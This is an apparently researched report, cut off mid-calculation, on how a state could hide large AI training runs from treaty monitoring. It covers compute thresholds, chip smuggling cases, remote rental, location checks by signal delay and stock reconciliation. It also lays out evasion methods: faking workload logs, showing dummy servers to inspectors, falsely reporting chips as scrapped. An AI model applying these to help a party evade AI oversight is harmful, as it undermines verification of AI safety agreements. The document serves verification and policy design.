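# How a determined state could hide advanced AI development from global monitoring

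## What monitors look for and what a hidden project needs

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a long computation that adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model. Running the finished model is a separate stage called inference. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized processors and several months. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to restrict training above a certain size, because they fear that more capable systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. A state that holds back while its rival continues may end up weaker. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that, for this reason, states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on everyone else's.

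Suppose such an agreement is in force and a wealthy state wants to train a large model anyway. If it signed, it has accepted inspections and has to get around them. If it refused to sign, it only has to keep other governments from noticing until they can no longer interfere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the ways its own proposal could fail. In either case the state is running a hidden project, meaning an AI development effort that breaks the agreement's limits and that the state conceals from monitors. The "inspected state" is the state under suspicion, even if it never signed and admits no inspectors, and the "inspecting side" is the governments or international body checking on it.

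As of late 2026, no global regime monitors AI training. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and they repeated this in the conference version published in July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Claims about what monitoring would catch are therefore partly forecasts about equipment that nobody has yet built or tried to defeat.

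### The arithmetic of a training run

Specialists measure training by counting arithmetic operations. One operation is a FLOP. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware, and the two are easy to confuse. The size of a run is a simple product:

training FLOP = chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for training or running large models. Analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilization is the fraction of top speed that chips achieve in a real run. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.

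Take 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), so this run would be about 35 times larger. The 40% figure is an assumption. Scher and colleagues use 50% in their own cost estimates, and chips also run faster when they work with less precise numbers. An error of a factor of two matters little here, because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The trade-off between the terms matters more, since a state with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total in 1,000 days if it can wait and stay hidden that long.

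### Where the lines sit

The training compute thresholds in law and in the proposals differ enormously in size, and they also differ in purpose. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 places obligations on models above 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Neither law forbids training a model above its threshold.

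The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, does forbid it. The draft bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft also gives a limit of 10^23 for post-training, meaning additional training of an existing model. Other proposals set looser or stricter limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, that set the ban at 10^27. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a proposed cap of 10^21, which a single H100 would reach in a month.

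The formula turns each threshold into hardware. The figures below assume H100s at 40% utilization.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, any training | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 3 | 4 minutes |
| MIRI draft, post-training | 10^23 | Ban | 29 | 42 minutes |
| MIRI draft, new training | 10^24 | Ban | 290 | 7 hours |
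| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | 2,900 | 3 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Obligations on the developer | 29,000 | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | 290,000 | 290 days |

Whether a state could hide a violation therefore depends on how much computing power the violation requires. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so a state could break the MIRI ban with roughly $9 million worth of chips, a small sum for a government. The 100,000-chip cluster would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building. Some well-known models already exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

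The thresholds will also become outdated. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a result that once took 290 chips would take about four. This is why their draft restricts some AI research as well as training, and why the EU law provides for the Commission to revise its threshold.

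A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce because inspectors must know how long the chips ran and what they were doing. Some proposals therefore cap hardware too. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second, as Koopmanschap and Barten record it, equals 100,000 H100s at full speed, and inspectors can check it by counting chips. The MIRI draft allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but eighteen such sets could do it in about 100 days if they could work together over slow links. Low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips rarely exchange updates, is meant to make that possible.

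### What the project needs and who might see it

A hidden project with 100,000 chips also needs power, cooling and a building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100e at about 10 megawatts, so 100,000 would draw about 100. Grid records can reveal a load that large, whether the inspecting side gets them by consent or by espionage. Practically all of the electricity turns into heat, so satellites can be used to look for infrared emissions and large cooling equipment. The building is less revealing than one might expect, because 10,000 H100e fit into roughly 2,000 square meters.

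Inside the building, ordinary training needs very fast links because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Inspectors with access can measure or limit that traffic. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be fast enough to send out a model's text answers but too slow for training updates.

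A hidden project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for the research they want to restrict. That is few enough for intelligence services and interviewers to follow, and any of them might talk. Banks have records of payments, and governments could require them to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Customs agencies have records of imported chips. A run that lasts months has to stay hidden through every inspection in that time, without any disgruntled employee reporting it. At sites open to inspectors, they can use logs of chip-hours to check whether enough computing is missing to account for a forbidden run.

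Verification researchers mostly favor tracking chips over the other inputs. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so inspectors can account for chips with the least intrusion. Scher and Thiergart also prefer following chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because they expect the search to be difficult and partly because many scattered sites may come to work as one. The natural tool is a chip register, which records the owner and location of every AI chip made.

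### Three classes of monitoring

Which of these channels is open depends on who consents. Wasil and colleagues sort ten monitoring methods on that basis.

National technical means don't require the inspected state's consent. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, and governments can also intercept signals. Whistleblowers fit this category imperfectly. A foreign government can offer them rewards without the state's consent, but Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state may physically prevent its employees from making contact.

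Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which the inspected state must allow. Once inside, inspectors can try workload classification, inferring what a computer is doing from external measurements such as power draw and network traffic. They can also use recomputation, rerunning a sample of the logged work on trusted hardware to check whether the log is accurate.

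Hardware-dependent methods require rules for the chips themselves, so chip makers must cooperate. A chip might report its location, or send an alert when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Such a report is called an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, location or activity. This class of methods is the least mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could circumvent both on-chip features and separate monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress.

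A state outside the agreement faces only the first class, together with whatever export controls keep chips away from it. This is a significant advantage. Harack and colleagues observe that states cannot reliably learn from outside what another state is computing, so unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation. A satellite may find a building with 100 megawatts of cooling, but it cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a chatbot serving customers. A signatory faces all three classes, and it cannot turn inspectors away without risk, because the inspecting side could treat the refusal itself as a violation. However, a signatory is allowed to own large data centers full of AI chips, which provide excellent cover for a hidden project.

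Every method also has a false alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it flags as suspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100e need. If a method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to visit 100 to 300 innocent sites. Factories and hospitals that use similar amounts of electricity could also be flagged, and the estimate doesn't include them.

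### Three places to hide

Baker and colleagues consider a state compliant if everything it declares is true and within the rules, and it makes no undeclared use of large amounts of AI computing. A declared site is a data center that the state has reported and opened to monitoring. Undeclared use must take place on either declared chips or undeclared ones, and the undeclared chips may be in a known data center, in a building of their own, or in small lots across the country. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem slightly differently, treating the escape of new chips from tracking as a separate category. Together, the two schemes identify three places where a cheating state could hide AI development.

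A hidden project can use dark compute, which is working AI chips that the inspecting side does not know about or cannot locate. These chips may come from a stockpile that predates the agreement, from secret production, or from diversion, which means moving chips from a lawful or declared destination to an undeclared one. A large amount of dark compute may already exist. The research group Epoch AI could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

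A state can use sites that monitors don't know about, whether one concealed building or many small rooms. A secret data center usually needs uncounted chips too, which helps inspectors. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, Koopmanschap and Barten note, inspectors only have to find what already existed when the agreement began.

A state can also use known sites for undeclared work, training on chips that inspectors have already counted while the logs show inference or scientific computing. It then has to defeat the workload checks, but it doesn't need to smuggle chips or build a hidden site.

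Baker and colleagues conclude that a monitoring regime is about as good as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. If the regime would catch 90% of diversions and 80% of secret sites but only 30% of disguised workloads, its real detection rate is closer to 30%. They also suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit, because a state might stay just under the limit in two places at once and combine the results.

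Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unknown sites to be the weakest part of monitoring, because the other two problems concern chips that inspectors already know about. They estimate that outside observers can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100e or more when nobody is trying to hide them. They admit that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days produce about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 35 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

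## Smuggling and diverting AI chips

No AI treaty exists, so the closest real test of how a state might evade one is the American effort since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Brokers found ways to supply Chinese firms with the chips, and prosecutors, journalists and researchers have documented part of the trade. Their record is the best available evidence on how a state might divert chips to build up hidden computing power, although most of the documented smugglers were merchants working for profit.

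The US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In January 2026 it began licensing, case by case, sales of the H200, which is closely related to the H100. A shipment that was smuggling in one year could be legal in another, so totals for different years aren't fully comparable.

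### The routes

In most documented schemes, a company outside China buys servers, tells the seller that it will use them itself, and sends them on. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China, collected the main prosecutions up to March 2026. In one, prosecutors say, four people used a real-estate company in Tampa, Florida, to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In another, which officials named Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers put a fictitious brand on the chips and falsely described the goods for export.

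Smuggling chips in larger volumes seems to require a more convincing buyer. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies buy much larger lots directly from chip makers or server builders and re-export a portion. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a legitimate reason to order thousands of chips and can show visitors a working data center.

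Some investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, worked this way. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch's low estimate for the number that reached China is zero. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

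The biggest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US indicted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a pass-through company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. The table lists the main cases, with chip counts from Epoch where available. Most of the charges remain unproven.

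| Case | Stage reached | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Charges against three people | $390 million | No count |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Charges against two people | Tens of millions of dollars | About 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa), November 2025 | Charges against four people | $3.89 million in payments from China | 400 older chips, or 126 H100e |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | One guilty plea, charges against two others | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 that reached China |
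| Supermicro, March 2026 | Indictment of three people | $2.5 billion | About 80,000, or 141,000 H100e |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | Charges against three people | $170 million, attempted | 750 servers ordered |

Even the small cases matter under a strict treaty. Running 290 H100s for 100 days would break the MIRI draft's ban on new training. The chips in the Gatekeeper case amount to six times that number, and those in the Tampa case would break the ban in about 230 days.

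Smuggling raises the price of AI chips, but not by enough to stop a government. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, 290 H100s would cost roughly $14 million to $18 million instead of $9 million, and a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $5 billion to $6 billion instead of $3 billion. The risk of exposure is a bigger problem than the markup, since every purchase involves a seller, a freight company, a bank and at least two customs services.

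### How many chips got through

Estimates of smuggling have risen quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. Two years later, its researchers estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but said the total could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They modeled the two routes described above, using known cases where they could to set the number of front companies and the size of orders, and ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

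As a rough check from the Chinese side, CNAS also searched three online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have added up to around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can claim to have any amount.

Epoch's April 2026 estimate is the most thorough so far. It combines two separate calculations and puts the total smuggled to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

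The export-side calculation starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Epoch then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered cases, which gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The calculation from the Chinese side starts with sellers:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that passes through sellers

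For 2024, Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that around 82% of smuggled chips passed through these sellers and that end users arranged the rest themselves. With wider ranges for 2025, these assumptions give a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The two results agree fairly well, but they rely on some of the same press reports, and Epoch took much of its seller model from CNAS. An estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e through 2025, also started from the CNAS figure, so the agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it appears. The case count also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of its 282,000 H100e. If both had stayed secret, the known total would be about 30,000.

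Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so it now ships as much computing power in a month as smugglers moved in two years. Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of China's total computing capacity, about a third. If the global percentage holds steady, the amount of smuggled computing power will still grow, because quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

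At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, all 660,000 H100e together would perform about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is above every threshold in the earlier table. However, the chips belong to many buyers. The House committee cites press reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using "several thousand" of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and a US official said these were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. If "several thousand" means 4,000, they equal about 10,000 H100e at the conversion rate that Epoch's figures imply, which is still far more than a state would need to break the MIRI ban.

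### How the cases came to light

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so brokers advertised for customers, which made many of the smugglers easy to find. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors online in 2024 and spoke with 25 of them. Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to a House committee that journalists from *The Information* had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks.

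Business records exposed other smuggling schemes. In the ALX case, the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from the chips' stated users. A broker who called himself William arranged an order so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Encrypted text messages have also revealed smuggling to China and Russia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

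Some of the evidence comes from records that governments published. C4ADS searched trade records and identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares two sets of customs statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show which servers held restricted chips, and customs services sometimes classify the same goods differently.

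A state running a hidden project would leave fewer of these traces. It would not need to advertise, it could pay through a company with no visible link to the user, and it could stop publishing customs and procurement data. It would still depend on foreign sellers and shippers, who keep their own records.

How much has nobody found? Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have detected somewhere between 10% and 80% of diverted computing capacity, with a median of 25%. It had no measured rate for chips and took guidance from tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. The choice drives the answer. Dividing the 282,000 H100e in known cases by 80% gives about 350,000, and dividing by 10% gives 2.8 million. (Epoch's own figures are lower than such a division would suggest because it discounts the allegations first.)

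These rates also describe eventual detection. Epoch notes that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, which makes detection easier than interception. Late detection helps with counting smuggled chips but is much less useful for stopping a training run. According to the Supermicro indictment, $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, and the public learned of it ten months later. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company well before the indictment, but servers that had already arrived could have completed several 100-day runs by then.

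### Renting chips abroad

A firm that cannot import chips can use them remotely in other countries, which was largely legal until November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

Chinese companies made heavy use of this. According to reports that the House committee cites, Alibaba trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers, and ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. At the same conversion rate, those chips equal about 90,000 H100e, which is close to the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example and more than in any prosecuted case except Supermicro. Epoch's smuggling estimates exclude rented chips.

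Renters can also use chips abroad without sending much data over a network. Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to train models there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the claim.

A state that rents chips abroad does not have to buy, ship, house or power them. But all the computing then happens in a foreign building whose owner can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A treaty body could therefore discover the project without access to the cheating state, if the host country helped and the provider knew who its customer really was. Intermediaries make it difficult for providers to identify their customers.

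In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) closed part of this gap by announcing a rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to a data center if they know it will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Owners of foreign data centers can also need authorization to start providing such access with chips they already have, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

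The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the set amount at roughly 750 H100s at full speed. This is low by commercial standards but not by those of a strict treaty, since 750 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. Data centers that share workloads count as one, so a customer cannot simply divide its order among linked sites. If a data center will not identify its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is too early to say how well these rules work.

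### Inspecting buyers and keeping a register

The oldest countermeasure is the end-use check, in which an official or the manufacturer visits the buyer and looks for the goods. Smugglers have beaten these checks by learning of an inspection in advance and presenting substitute machines, according to Allen's testimony, and prosecutors allege something similar in the Supermicro case. Checks inside China are also difficult to carry out. In a letter quoted by the House committee, members of Congress wrote that visits to check chipmaking equipment there require prior permission from Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by security personnel.

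Advance notice of inspections makes it possible to deceive inspectors with dummy servers, but cryptography could make this harder. Nvidia's two latest chip generations can produce a signed attestation that the hardware is genuine, which a dummy server cannot do. Inspectors could then check a signature as well as a label, though the signature is reliable only if nobody has stolen the signing keys.

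One-off visits also cannot show how many chips a buyer should have, but a chip register could. In the simplest design, the manufacturer records each chip's identity when it leaves the factory, every seller reports each transfer, and inspectors compare the entries with what they find on site. In the Megaspeed affair, import records happened to serve the same purpose. They showed 136,000 chips, while the count on site was 86,000, so investigators knew that they had to look for 50,000 chips and whom to ask.

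No government keeps a full register of controlled chips. In 2025, CNAS proposed that BIS require notification whenever these chips are exported, re-exported or change owners, which would supply most of the entries for such a register. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on how chips get from seller to buyer. It recommends certified distributors, approved freight companies, tags attached at the point of sale and digital shipping documents that are harder to forge.

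Parts of such a system are appearing. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned recipients there are exempt but must report every month. Malaysia has said its data centers will have to disclose chip imports and electricity use. The US government had pushed for this since at least early 2025, when it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

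A chip register would have to be extremely accurate. Epoch has counted 20.2 million leading AI chips, and a register that was right about 99.5% of them would still leave inspectors unable to account for about 100,000. Some of those would be broken, scrapped or misfiled, but inspectors could not tell from the register which ones.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A register shows where a chip should be. To learn where it is, inspectors could measure how long it takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, usually called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so:

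distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after one millisecond must be within 150 kilometers of the sender. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the chip is usually closer. Inspectors who want proof must still use the speed of light in their calculation, because the operator might have a radio link that is faster than fiber.

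The operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, unless the operator has extracted the chip's key and used it to let another device near the landmark reply instead. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

Timing a chip's reply to a landmark is well suited to export controls. If the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the strait in Malaysia, a reply from Malaysia could arrive within a millisecond or two. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds, a difference that even a crude measurement can detect.

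Finer distinctions are much harder because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every tenth of a millisecond that inspectors cannot account for adds 15 kilometers to the possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Light takes about 0.2 milliseconds to travel that distance and back.

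A circle with that radius covers some 3,200 square kilometers, about twice the area of Greater London. That is precise enough to show that a chip has not left Malaysia for China. But under a treaty, the inspected state may own chips lawfully, so inspectors have to know whether a chip is in the declared data center or in a warehouse across town. They cannot tell by measuring delay from a distance. A landmark inside the declared site should work better, since the message would no longer cross public networks, but the chip's own processing time would still make the result less precise.

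Smuggled chips can also fail to reply to location checks. Inspectors can at least learn from a missing reply which chip has disappeared and who last owned it, which CNAS sees as a main benefit of the checks. But honest owners also switch chips off, break them and throw them away. If a hypothetical 1% of 20.2 million chips stopped replying in a year for innocent reasons, inspectors would have about 200,000 disappearances to explain. A diversion on the scale of the Supermicro case would involve less than half that many chips and could be hidden among them.

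### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. In early December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

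The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which allows periodic inspections or inventories instead of location signals and gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Smugglers have already deceived inspectors, which suggests that she is right to worry. The requirement would apply only when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so chips already installed abroad would not be covered until they changed hands.

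Industry and its critics disagree about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

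Nvidia then acted on its own, announcing on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). A program on each server collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system uses this data and communication delay to check whether a chip is at its authorized location, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

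The system covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no date for the requirement and has not explained how it will verify location during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has named no penalties for customers who refuse. Because the software runs on the customer's server, it mostly helps honest customers demonstrate their compliance.

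Beijing dislikes the idea of chips that send information to an American company. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing calls in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. In November 2026 American senators renewed their push for the bill after allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the allegations "groundless", according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. The objection to tracking would also apply under a treaty, because a government that suspects a backdoor will not want a rival's software in its data centers. The treaty would therefore need a tracking system that both sides can examine.

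### How a treaty would differ

The smugglers in these cases faced weak enforcement. CNAS estimates that three reported deals earned about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls on every kind of product. The United States also had no reward program for people who reported chip smuggling. A 3% leak under those conditions does not show that 3% would leak under a well-funded treaty.

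Under export controls, manufacturers can sell millions of chips to thousands of buyers, and governments then try to stop some of those chips from crossing one border. A treaty among all the countries that make AI chips could also act earlier in the supply chain, by requiring every new chip to go directly from the factory to a monitored data center. Brokers and resellers would then have no lawful stock to divert, so a hidden project would have to take chips from a guarded shipment or from a site that inspectors visit.

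A cheating state would have some advantages over commercial smugglers. CNAS observed in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs, rather than state-backed networks, seemed to run most of the smuggling to China. A government could also use its intelligence services and customs officers, and it could be far more patient. It might need to divert only a few hundred chips, whereas commercial smugglers moved hundreds of thousands.

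Control at the factory also depends on knowing who the customer is. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced nearly three million AI chip components for the Chinese design firm Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products. In October 2024, researchers found one of these components inside a processor from Huawei, which American rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020.

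## Stockpiles, secret chip production and gaps in the count

A state can hide chips without smuggling them. It can buy them lawfully before an agreement begins and leave some out of its declaration, report working chips as scrapped, or make chips at home and understate the output. These methods can work because inspectors have to reconstruct a stock that built up over years when no law required anyone to keep count.

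### Chips that never enter the count

Buying early is the simplest method because it breaks no rule at the time. Large buyers can also move quickly. While Nvidia could still sell its H20 chip in China, three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million for over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Delivery would have more than doubled the number of H20s in the country. Nothing suggests these firms meant to hide the chips, but a government that expected to sign an agreement in a year could place similar orders and later declare only part of them.

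The main weakness of this plan is that the seller also has records. If Nvidia's books show 1.3 million chips and the state declares one million, inspectors will ask about the rest. Chips that have changed owners many times are safer to leave undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten break down the 4.5 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named company. About 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The chips' locations are even less certain. Epoch has identified the buildings that hold just 15% of the world's leading chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

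Outside estimates of China's total compute also vary widely. Because of this, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urges the US government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, and expresses hope that officials already have a better secret estimate. Inspectors will struggle to challenge a low declaration if their own estimates differ by more than the amount they suspect is missing.

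A state could also hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, which would matter more in later years, as chips wear out. Suppose a state has 10 million AI chips and replaces each after five years, so two million leave service every year. If it falsely reports scrapping 5% of those, it gains 100,000 hidden working chips annually. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a rule that would make this harder. States would have to keep data-center chips in factories, data centers, storage sites or "elimination facilities", except for limited periods in transit between them. Inspectors at an elimination facility could read each chip's identifier and watch its destruction before removing it from the register.

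No such procedure can help with chips that the state reports as destroyed before the agreement began. A pile of shredded circuit boards doesn't show how many working chips went into it. Inspectors would have to either accept the owner's paperwork or treat every undocumented chip as missing, which would put honest owners with poor records under suspicion.

### Reconstructing the stock

The basic method is the same as a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors work out how many chips a state should have and subtract the number they can find:

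expected stock = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips lost or scrapped

gap = expected stock − chips counted at declared sites

Each term comes from different records and has its own error. The table gives a made-up example for the whole world, so imports and exports cancel out. In it, manufacturers have made 100 million H100e, a little over 8 million have been scrapped or lost, and inspectors have counted most of the rest.

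| Step | Million H100e | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Made, according to factory and sales records | 100 | ±0.6 |
| Scrapped or lost, according to owners | 8.2 | ±0.8 |
| Counted at declared sites | 91.3 | ±0.1 |
| Gap | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

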